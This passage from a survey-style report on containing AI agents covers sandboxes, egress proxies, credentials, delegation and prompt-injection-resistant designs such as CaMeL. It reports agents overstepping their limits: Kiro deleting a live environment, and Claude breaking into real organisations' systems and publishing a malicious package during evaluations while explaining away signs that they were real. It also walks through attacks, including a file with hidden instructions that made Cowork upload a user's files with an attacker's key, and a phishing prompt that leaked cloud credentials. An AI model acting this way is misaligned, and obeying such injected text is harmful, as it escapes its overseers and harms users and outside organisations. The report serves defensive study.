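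But if the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and kept code execution in the VM, so the agent could still answer the user and help fix the problem. Anthropic says this had minimal effect on security, since the VM still controls which files and networks the code can reach.

That holds for code inside the VM. Anthropic also moved locally installed tools to the host, because inside the VM they were hard to audit, broke when the VM was updated and sometimes needed to work with other programs on the computer. The VM doesn't limit what these tools do. Anthropic treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which to allow.

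Anthropic made a similar change to agents on its own servers, for somewhat different reasons. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* lists three problems with keeping everything in one container: the model can't begin until the container has started, the agent's code runs next to the credentials, and the whole run is lost if the container crashes. With the loop outside the container, the model can start work before any container exists, and a separate log records the run. According to Anthropic figures reported in Trilogy AI's *The Plumbing Wars*, the median wait for the model's first output fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

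If an agent's loop runs on the host, it is only as secure as the host. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter arrangement for agents that might break out of their sandbox and alter the records of what they did. The agent runs in one VM, and a supervisor that enforces the rules and keeps the log runs in another. The processor's security features protect each VM's memory from the other VM and from the host. All the agent's file and network requests go through the supervisor, so taking over the agent's VM doesn't let an attacker change the rules or erase the log.

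In tests on a development board, file performance and the delay for small network messages worsened by less than 15%, while the maximum data transfer rate fell by half or more. Abdollahi and colleagues expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks. But Airlock requires changes to the processor's firmware, so an ordinary company could not simply install it.

### Folders shared with the host

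Sandboxes mount a folder from the host, making it available inside the sandbox, so that the agent can work on the user's files. However strong the isolation is, the agent can damage whatever the user has mounted. Prasakis's micro-VM sandbox, SideKernel, automatically mounts the current project, which may be the most valuable thing on a developer's machine. Prasakis accepts this risk and notes that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in the project.

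Cowork offers three settings for a mounted folder: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. The third would have helped in the case of the 48,218 deleted files if it had covered the live project. That setting would probably not prevent every loss, since a program that can write to a file can usually replace its contents. Links that lead out of the mounted folder are a risk here too, so the software must find a link's destination before checking whether the agent may access it.

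Changes to a mounted folder can also have effects outside the sandbox later, for example when the developer runs code the agent edited. Codex reduces this risk by keeping a project's version history and the agent's settings read-only, even when the rest of the folder is writable.

Project settings caused a different problem in Claude Code. When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the developer had answered. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings as it started, and those settings could name commands to run automatically, so a developer who only wanted to review a stranger's project could end up running the stranger's code.

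Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making the software wait for the user's agreement before reading a project's settings. Previously, the trust prompt appeared after the software had read them, too late to control what had already happened. The fix follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which also applies at start-up.

### Lost visibility and home-made components

Isolation can make an agent harder to watch. Many companies install endpoint detection software on staff computers to look for signs of an attack in running programs. Cowork's VM appears to this software as a single process whose contents it can't inspect. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of the agent's activity afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that relies on these logs may take longer to notice a failure, so it depends more on the VM to limit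 the damage in the meantime.

Another drawback of isolation is that engineers must write new software to connect the agent to everything else. Anthropic reports failures in the code it wrote around the standard components in its products, but not in the components themselves, which include gVisor, seccomp and the VM software. Anthropic's code contained the flaws in reading project settings and a network filter that let data leave through a permitted address. Anthropic attributes the difference to years of attackers testing the standard components, which has given their developers time to find and repair flaws.

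This is one company's experience, and the escape vulnerabilities published for Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor in 2026 show that established components still have serious flaws. But many people look for flaws in widely used software, and a fix reaches everyone who installs updates. A company that writes its own filter has to find the flaws itself, or hope that the first outsider to find one reports it.

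## Restricting network access and credentials

An agent in a sandbox can affect the outside world only through shared folders and network connections, unless it breaks out. Most network services require a credential. Engineers can therefore restrict which addresses the agent can contact and what its credentials allow it to do there.

### How an egress proxy decides

An egress proxy is a program that all traffic leaving a sandbox must pass through. Docker offers micro-VM sandboxes for agents and runs their proxy on the host, where the agents can't bypass it.

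Suppose the agent repairing the login module tries to install a package. The installer requests a connection through the proxy to the package registry, the public site that supplies packages. If the site's name is on the proxy's allowlist, the proxy opens the connection. Otherwise it blocks the connection and the installation fails. Docker's proxy also logs each decision, so engineers can later see which sites the agent tried to reach.

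Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can read little more than the site's name. An inspecting proxy decrypts each request, checks the contents and encrypts them again for the real site. This lets it check which page a program requests, what data the program sends and whose account it uses. An inspecting proxy takes more upkeep, because every program in the sandbox has to accept its certificate. It also handles passwords and private data in readable form.

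A simple proxy that lets an agent contact a site also lets it use any of the site's functions. If the login agent is allowed to download the project from a code-hosting site, it may also be able to upload the project to a stranger's account there. Anthropic used to think of its allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now suggests treating each entry as a grant of capability. Before adding an address, an engineer needs to consider what an attacker could do with every function of the site, including those the agent doesn't need.

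A site's features can change after the engineer has approved its address. For example, a site that once offered only downloads might add file uploads. Anthropic raises the same concern about tools that run on someone else's server, since their owner can change them at any time, whereas a user can keep a locally installed tool at a fixed version.

### Files sent to someone else's account

An outside party reported to Anthropic an attack that got files past the network allowlist in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The allowlist included the address of Anthropic's service because Cowork can't work without calling the model. In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key (a credential for calling a service). Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's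 key. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist. The VM worked as designed, but the files still ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account.

Anthropic couldn't take its own address off the list. Instead, it put a proxy inside the VM that inspects requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those carrying the token issued for that VM's session. The proxy rejects any other key, even a valid one. It also blocks optional parts of a request that could make Anthropic's server fetch a web address for the agent, which would have given the agent another way around the network restrictions.

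The check has to happen in the VM because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's request. But an agent with full control of the VM could presumably interfere with the proxy.

The repair also covers only one address. Any other permitted site where anyone can open an account, such as a file-storage service, has the same weakness. Anthropic could fix its own service because it issues the tokens. For another company's service, the sandbox operator would need a proxy that accepts only the operator's own credential.

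### The phishing exercise

In a February 2026 exercise, Claude Code sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise began with an email to an employee that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. It asked the employee to run something and included a prompt ready to paste.

Anthropic argues that only limits on the environment would have worked, because the instruction came from the user. An approval prompt would have gone to the person the attacker had already persuaded. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given that script would have acted as the model did. Training could make the model more suspicious of such requests, but an attacker can reword the prompt and needs to succeed only once.

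Either hiding the credentials or blocking the outside address would have stopped this leak, but sometimes only one of these limits works. If the attacker had chosen an address on the allowlist, only hiding the credentials would have worked. In the Cowork case, the agent needed the user's files to do its job, so they couldn't be hidden and only the network check could protect them. A company needs both limits because it can't know which one an attack will get around.

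After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string of text to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Indirect routes to the internet

A sandbox's network rules apply only to its own connections. If the sandbox can reach an internal service that can reach the internet, data may leave through that service.

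Many companies run a package mirror, an internal server that downloads packages from the public registry and keeps copies, so a sandbox with no internet access can still install them. But a flaw or a loose setting in the mirror could let an agent use the mirror's internet connection for something else, as in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.

To find everything a sandbox can reach, an engineer has to list the services it can contact, then the services those can contact, and so on until nothing new appears. Suppose the login agent's sandbox can contact only a package mirror, a test database and a deployment service. The mirror can reach the internet and the deployment service can reach the customers' servers, so a rule that permits only three internal addresses creates possible paths to both. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, an untrusted mirror needs limits too.

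One such limit is to load the mirror with approved packages in advance and cut its internet connection. The agent then has to wait for a person whenever it needs any other package. Another is to give each group of sandboxes its own copy of a service, which costs more to run but keeps a fault in one group from reaching the others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case without such separation, in which an attacker who has taken over part of a customer-support agent moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

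Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April 2026 and closed some of these routes. Anthropic retired shared internal services, blocked all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. To do this, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features.

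### Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

Cowork stores the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords. The VM receives only a session token with fewer permissions than the user has. An administrator can cancel the token without locking the user out.

Docker's proxy handles outside services in a similar way. The engineer stores a secret on the host and links it to a particular service. The agent sends its request without the secret, and the proxy adds it on the way out. Since the agent never sees the secret, it can't log it or send it to the wrong address.

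The agent can still use the secret without seeing it. If it sends a request to deploy a broken login module, the proxy will attach the deployment key. The credential must therefore permit as little as possible. The engineer who creates it has to set those limits in the cloud provider's access settings, because Docker does not set them.

Many developers start with a long-lived API key because it is the fastest way to get an agent working. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that such a key works for anyone who has it, gives broad access to the service, and is often left unprotected in settings files and logs. NIST recommends tokens that change often, permit only a few operations and work with only one service. Some tokens also require the program to prove that it holds a separate private key, so a thief who has copied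 only the token can't use it.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. A thief who copies a token at a random moment can use it for half its lifetime on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and seven and a half minutes for a 15-minute token. But at ten actions a second, the thief could still take 4,500 actions in that time. Expiry helps even less if an attacker is steering the agent through prompt injection, because the agent will keep obtaining fresh tokens. Narrow permissions limit the damage from both theft and prompt injection.

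The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and to let them expire when the job is done. They also recommend checking every request at a central decision point, which would prevent an agent from relying on an old approval. Each request then has to wait for another service to answer, and if that service breaks down, agents that fail closed stop working. The agencies openly accept drawbacks of this kind and tell organisations to put containing risk ahead of efficiency.

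### Delegation and the confused deputy

An agent normally works on someone's behalf, so a service has to determine whose permissions apply. NIST advises against the simplest arrangement, in which users give the agent their own passwords, because the service can then no longer distinguish the agent from the person. An agent that can ask its user questions might also request a password during a task. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, warns against using its question feature to request sensitive information.

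OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a user delegate access without sharing a password. The user signs in to the service directly and approves a list of permissions. The service then issues a token that carries only those permissions, and the agent presents it with each request. MCP uses OAuth as its main method of authorising agents, according to the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

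OAuth permissions are often broad, such as access to all of a user's files. NIST points to an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that can describe a permission more precisely, such as a single payment of a fixed amount. A newer proposal, Transaction Tokens, would pass along the original request's limits when one service or agent calls another, so that permissions shrink at each step.

Limits on the agent alone are not enough if it serves people with different permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches and can write to every part of a company's file systems. An insider who doesn't belong to the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the insider doesn't. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when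 someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority for them.

A service can prevent this by checking more than the agent's own permissions. If U is the set of actions the requesting user may take, A the set the agent may take and T the set the task requires, then:

permitted actions = U ∩ A ∩ T

The service allows an action only if it belongs to all three sets. Deleting the logs is in A but not in U for this insider, so the service refuses. If an IT administrator asked only for a patch, deleting the logs would be in both U and A but not in T, so the service would still refuse.

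T is the hardest of the three to determine because an agent's actions are hard to predict. U can also be unclear. Booth and colleagues ask how to treat information that an agent has combined from several sources, since a user might be entitled to see each piece but not the combined result.

Checking the user's permissions doesn't stop prompt injection, because the agent is still working for a legitimate user. In the Cowork attack, the user and Claude were both allowed to read the files. The attacker wasn't, but no check looked at the attacker's permissions. David C's rule is that an agent's privileges should drop to the level of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Applying it would require a record of where each piece of text came from. Booth and colleagues propose to explore tracking the origin of prompts and data so that access decisions can take it into account.

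### Whose identity an agent should have

There are three main ways to give an agent an identity.

| Arrangement | What the service checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the user's account | The user's permissions | A mistake can reach everything the user can |
| The agent has its own account | The agent's permissions | It may do things for users that they couldn't do themselves |
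| The agent has its own identity, linked to a user | Both sets of permissions | Every service has to understand the link |

Letting an agent use its user's account is convenient, particularly for a developer whose agent works on a laptop. Nobody has to set up a new account, and the agent can't exceed the user's permissions. But those permissions cover the user's whole job, so they are usually far broader than one task requires. The company also can't block the agent without blocking the user, and its logs record the agent's actions as the user's.

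Government and industry guidance favours separate identities for agents. The Australian guidance, from six agencies, recommends making each agent a "distinct principal" with its own cryptographic keys. It also recommends keeping a register of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and refusing any agent that isn't on it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from an industry group, says companies must treat agents as distinct identities. It recommends extending existing access systems to cover them instead of building new ones.

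A separate identity doesn't solve the problem by itself. The agencies also give the example of a procurement agent with its own identity and broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can use that access to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

NIST's blog post takes the third approach, in which agents have their own credentials and permissions, linked to the identity of the user or system operating them. Anthropic has not settled on an approach for agents that work across several companies' products, but expects a blend of separate and inherited identity. The third approach has the strongest case in principle because two sets of permissions limit the agent, but it only works where services can recognise an agent and check both sets.

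NIST is still working out what to recommend. Its concept paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which runs the project, has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* says the centre has yet to decide whether to build a demonstration (SI, for "Super Intelligence", is its current term for AI).

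The project starts with agents inside companies, where one organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Agents that consumers use with a shop or bank are a harder case, because the business has little control over their identity and may not know that an agent is involved if customers share their passwords. NIST says work on credentials linking such agents to their users is at an early stage, and that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

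### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter. According to a summary of that report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers could not use a system for 13 hours.

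The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says that Amazon's AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and that AWS required review by a second person only after the incident. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee who told the Financial Times about at least two outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

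Amazon disputed this account. It blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", rather than AI, and said the same misconfigured role could have caused the problem with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". It confirmed that it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

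The two sides disagree about whether to blame the AI, but both describe access that was too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but a person may have been less likely to do so. A human operator asked to fix a fault might hesitate before removing a whole live system, and the quoted employee said the engineers had let the AI work "without intervention". In either side's account, a role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the outage. Peer review can also prevent a repeat, but only if the reviewer notices the mistake.

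Docker argues that its sandbox would have contained Kiro because the operator's credentials would have stayed outside. That holds only if the engineer then gave the agent narrower access. An agent meant to repair a live service needs some power to change it, and the proxy can't determine how much. Docker also gives no source for the details in its account of the outage, including the wording of the engineer's prompt.

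A similar argument followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone later deleted the reference. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. The company said its systems had let an engineering team's error have a broader impact than they should have.

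### Tests that were connected to the real internet

Amazon discovered a misconfigured role when a service went down, but Anthropic did not notice for months that some of its sandboxes were misconfigured. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that some tests of Claude's hacking ability had open internet access. In these tests, Claude has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left them connected to the internet. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

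In six test runs, Claude entered the real systems of three organisations. In one run, it published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company that Claude had never tried to contact. The open network connection exposed organisations beyond those Claude had targeted.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and identified the three incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified the two organisations it could reach, neither of which had noticed anything. The response took days, but the earliest incident dated from April.

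The first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a January incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no further cases of similar severity. Each run in the four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so people monitoring the runs live would have had time to intervene.

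Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. By September it had concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. The false statement that Claude had no internet access made matters worse by giving it a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

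It also asks them to verify the isolation before every evaluation. The simplest test is to run a program inside the sandbox that tries to connect to several outside addresses, and to cancel the evaluation if any attempt succeeds. This takes seconds but covers only the routes the engineer thought of. Anthropic therefore recommends having the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

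A few trial runs may not be enough to find a gap in a sandbox. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular gap in any one run. Ten trial runs would reveal it with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, while an evaluation of 3,000 runs would reveal it with a probability of about 95%. Testers who want the same chance of finding the gap first need about as many trial runs as the evaluation has, which is why Anthropic advises testing at length. When Anthropic checked its internal evaluations after the incidents, it found other sandbox misconfigurations that models had already used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

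## Fixing in advance which actions are possible

Sandboxes and narrow credentials limit what an agent can reach, but the model still chooses what to do within those limits. In the designs below, ordinary program code makes part of that choice or can overrule it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can reliably meet this standard, so they describe six designs that can do less but resist prompt injection better.

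### Six design patterns

| Pattern | What untrusted text can still influence | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Nothing, since the model never sees the results of its actions | React to what it finds |
| Plan then execute | The contents of planned actions, but not which actions run | Change its plan midway |
| Map-reduce | The result for the one document that contains the text | Draw free-form conclusions from the documents |
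| Dual model | Values that the planning model passes on without reading | Plan according to what a document says |
| Code then execute | Values in a program, and which of its existing branches run | Take a step the program doesn't contain |
| Context minimisation | The choice of action, but not the wording of the reply | Refer back to the user's exact words |

An action selector limits a model to a fixed list of actions. For example, a customer-service model turns a question about a parcel into one of a few actions, such as fetching a link to the customer's last order and sending it directly to them.

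An assistant that uses plan-then-execute fixes its list of actions before it starts. To send today's schedule to the user's boss, it commits to reading the calendar and emailing the boss before it opens the calendar. Malicious text in a calendar entry can't add a third action or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email.

Map-reduce suits large numbers of documents. For example, a system collecting this month's invoices has a separate copy of the model read each file and allows it to answer only yes or no. At worst, a malicious file is wrongly counted as an invoice.

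Willison (2023) proposed the dual-model pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which is handled by a quarantined model without tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into a named variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. The code-then-execute pattern extends this by having the privileged model write a complete program in advance.

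Context minimisation protects against harmful instructions in the user's own prompt. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database search. The software then deletes the customer's words, and the model writes its reply from the search results.

These patterns fit some jobs much better than others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little from a fixed plan, because what strangers write should rarely determine which actions it takes. The agent repairing the login module, however, has to read the test results before it can choose which file to edit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list only the dual-model pattern as applicable to software engineering agents.

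### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the code-then-execute pattern with labels on data. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes an example from their paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker could have added an instruction to the notes for AI systems to use a different address.

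The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a program along these lines:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = extract(notes, "Bob's email address")
title    = extract(notes, "document Bob requested")
document = fetch(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the notes and labels them with their source and with who may read them.
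2. It asks the quarantined model for Bob's address. The model falls for the hostile line and returns the attacker's address. It can't do anything else for the attacker, such as forwarding the inbox, because it has no tools and the program is already fixed.
3. It gives the address the same untrusted label as the notes.
4. Before sending the email, it checks a policy that requires a trusted recipient. The address came from the notes and isn't among the user's known contacts, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

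The dual-model pattern alone would have sent the document to the attacker, because it doesn't track where the address came from. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in Willison's original design.

Bob's real address would carry the same untrusted label, since it also comes from the notes. The policy can distinguish it from the wrong address only if Bob is already a known contact. If he isn't, the user gets a question either way and has to spot the wrong one.

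Rules of this kind are called information-flow control. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes integrity labels, which record how far the system should trust a piece of data, from confidentiality labels, which record who may receive it. Here the integrity label on the address stopped the email. A confidentiality label listing the people allowed to read the document could also have stopped it.

### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

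AgentDojo is a benchmark of everyday tasks, such as banking and travel booking, with prompt injections planted in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" it. In later tests by other researchers, very few attacks got through, but CaMeL also left most of the tasks undone. *SecureClaw* (2026) covered the whole benchmark, *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) used only the banking tasks, and *CapLite* (2026) tested CaMeL with small language models.

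| Test | Successful attacks on CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Tasks completed in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29.9% | 60.8%, using SecureClaw's own defence |
| Garby and colleagues | 0 of 588 | 37.5% | 66.7–70.8%, using CaMeL without its policies |
| *CapLite* | 3 of 7,432 | 27.2%, under attack | 50.2%, under attack with no defence |

*Kairos* (2026) likewise found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the tasks when there was no attack, compared with 82.7% for an undefended agent.

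Better models would recover only some of this loss. Some of the small models in *CapLite* rarely wrote a working program, which more capable models should find easier. But Garby and colleagues nearly doubled the completion rate by turning the policies off, so strict rules cause much of the loss. Their percentages are rough, since they come from 16 tasks repeated three times. The planner also has to know the format of each tool's output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add this information to every tool's description, and presents this as a modest, one-time job.

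In the banking tests, fixing the plan early was enough to stop most attacks. Of 144 combinations of task and attack, 97 required an action that would never appear in a plan for that task. For example, an injection that tries to transfer money fails if the user only asked for a summary of recent payments. The one exception occurred when a task said to follow the instructions in a file, and the planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool. With the policies off, whoever had written the file could then choose the action.

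Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labelling. CaMeL changes a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, so a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. CaMeL also reruns failed programs in a loop outside the interpreter. An attempt can reveal one bit of a secret by being blocked or allowed by the policy, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

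Their own agent, Randori, runs on an interpreter that they proved free of such gaps using Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. With its rules enforced, it completed 65–75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. It completes more tasks partly because the plan can state in advance that a sensitive action may use certain untrusted data. Both successful attacks exploited such an exception. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. If the user has told the agent to trust a file, labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

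### Withdrawing tools and spreading labels

Taking tools away once the agent reads untrusted text is a simpler defence than tracking every value. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to establish when this works for plan-then-execute agents. The proofs compare the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same rules but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an injection can't make it reveal anything the imaginary agent wouldn't. An assistant may therefore send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, if the user wanted that, but may not add a password reset code.

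Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if it permanently loses every tool an injection could use no later than its first untrusted read. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers only one action. An agent that reads a hostile email and then a secret while it can still send messages may send the secret. Even if it loses that ability between the two reads, it may first send private information that was already in its memory.

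Similarly, if a user approves one use of the sending tool, an attacker can use an injection to send something else under that approval. Having the user approve the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who can time the agent's messages may still learn something.

Dongol's proofs cover only leaks, not injections that cause damage without revealing anything. They also don't apply when the model chooses each action as it goes, as the login agent does. And an agent that loses its sending tool after reading an email can't reply to that email.

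Labels can also restrict an agent more and more as it works. A cautious system treats everything an agent produces after reading sensitive data as sensitive, and researchers call the result label creep. If an agent makes m tool calls in random order and b of them return sensitive data, the first sensitive call comes on average at position (m + 1)/(b + 1). The rules may block that call and any after it. With 20 calls, an average of 10.5 calls, or about half, are at risk if one returns sensitive data, and 16.8 calls, or 84%, if four do.

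In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread when several agents share a task. Splitting the work among more agents reduced the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But the number of connections to monitor can grow as fast as the square of the number of agents. Even the best layout could not prevent label creep, so they argue that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels. The simulation involved no language models and counted labelled calls, so it doesn't show how many real tasks would fail.

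### Typed action contracts

A company that already has business software can put the checks on each action. In a typed action contract, a programmer defines an action's fields, the values they may take, who may use the action and which function carries it out. The model proposes an action by filling in the fields. A program then checks the proposal and runs the action only if the proposal passes.

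Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $48 lamp arrived broken, and the model proposes a refund of $480. The shop's program checks that:

- the agent has permission to issue refunds
- the proposal includes an order number, an amount and a reason
- the order exists and belongs to this customer
- the amount is within the limits.

If the customer paid p, has already received refunds of r on the order, and the shop allows automatic refunds up to L, then an automatic refund a must satisfy:

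0 < a ≤ min(p − r, L)

With p = $48, r = 0 and L = $100, the program will refund at most $48. It rejects the $480 and returns an error stating the maximum, so the model can correct the amount. A $150 refund on a more expensive lamp would wait for a person. None of these checks can establish whether the lamp was broken.

In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) tested a system of this kind in an application for managing customers and invoices. They compared the full system with a version that had its permission filter, validation and confirmation steps turned off. The application's own security checks stayed on in both.

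| | Full system | Checks turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, of 25 | 23 | 17 |
| Unsafe actions carried out | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks in which a person had to step in | 8 | 0 |
| Time per routine action | about 6.0 s | about 4.5 s |

Both unsafe actions changed the wrong customer's record. The user had permission and the data were valid, so the application accepted both changes. When the full system found three clients named John, it prompted the user to specify which one.

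Sohail and Haider attribute much of the higher completion rate to better error messages. When the full system rejected an incomplete record, it listed the missing fields and the model asked the user for them. Without that list, the model guessed and tried again. But people also helped with eight of the full system's tasks, so the checks alone don't explain the difference. The test used one application, one small model (GPT-4o-mini) and one attempt per task, and most of the tasks were designed to provoke failures that the system was built to catch.

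### Checking before and after each step

Contracts can also govern whole steps in a business process. ElBendary (2026), in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, proposes a cycle called propose-verify-act-verify. An agent proposes a plan for the step, and a separate verifier checks it against the contract. The agent then acts, and the verifier checks the result and compares the plan with a log of what happened. Mismatches go to a person. The design has six constraints:

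- Separate roles: no agent verifies its own work, and each verifier handles only one contract.
- Checks before deployment: designers look for contradictions between contracts, and a person approves the set.
- Binding to a process: every action carries an identifier for the business process and the particular run it belongs to.
- Isolation in time: agents lose their working memory at the end of each run.
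- Verified learning: an agent may save a plan to its long-term memory only if the plan matches the log.
- Deterministic verification: ordinary programs, not language models, check data formats, contract identities and other structural matters.

ElBendary applies this to CV screening. Each run covers one candidate, so a hidden instruction in one CV can't stay in memory and affect the next candidate. The contract specifies which information the agent may use to score the candidate. But a hidden instruction could cause the model to overrate a candidate's experience, and the inflated score would have a valid format. ElBendary leaves such errors of meaning to separate safeguards around the model.

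Nobody has yet tested the architecture. ElBendary supports it with arguments, several of which assume a log that no agent can alter, and says prototypes and adversarial tests are still needed. Until it is tested, its strength as a defence is unknown, and it is more useful to designers as a checklist.

### Proving that the harness follows its rules

Testing a harness covers only the actions that the testers try. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that a harness follows its policy whatever actions the model requests. The proof treats the model as a procedure that may return any action of a defined type, so the result doesn't depend on the model's training, intentions or ability.

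One implementation of this approach, for PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents, has an interface of four action types. Its policy lets the agent read files only in its workspace, call only allowlisted tools and take a limited number of steps.

The proof compares two models of the software, an abstract one that obeys the policy and a detailed one that describes how the software operates. Moon and Varshney prove that the two start in matching states, and that for every step the detailed model takes, the abstract model can take a matching step that leaves them in matching states again. By induction, they stay matched however many actions the AI model requests, so the detailed model never produces an effect that the policy forbids. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, checked each path through the software in 1.2–2.5 seconds.

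The most important assumption is effect exclusivity, which means everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the verified interface. If the agent can also open a network connection some other way, the proof doesn't cover that connection. Users must also trust Dafny and the code that turns the model's output into typed actions. The proof doesn't cover faults in the operating system or hardware, and Moon and Varshney recommend also running the harness in a sandbox.

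The policy may also be incomplete. Moon and Varshney had AI models write the formal specifications, and some of these specifications passed every check even though part of the policy had no effect. That part restricted the entries in a record, but the modelled software never added any entries, so it could not break the rule. Moon and Varshney propose a further check to detect such rules.

The proof guarantees more when the allowed actions are narrow. If the policy allows "run any shell command", the agent can do almost anything without breaking it. The proof would add little for the login agent, which needs a command line to run its tests. The method also can't check the content of what an agent writes, such as whether a message to a customer is true.

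### Harm from permitted actions

A series of permitted actions can still do harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can only find and move files. A prompt injection could make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. Confidentiality labels could prevent this if someone had applied them correctly.

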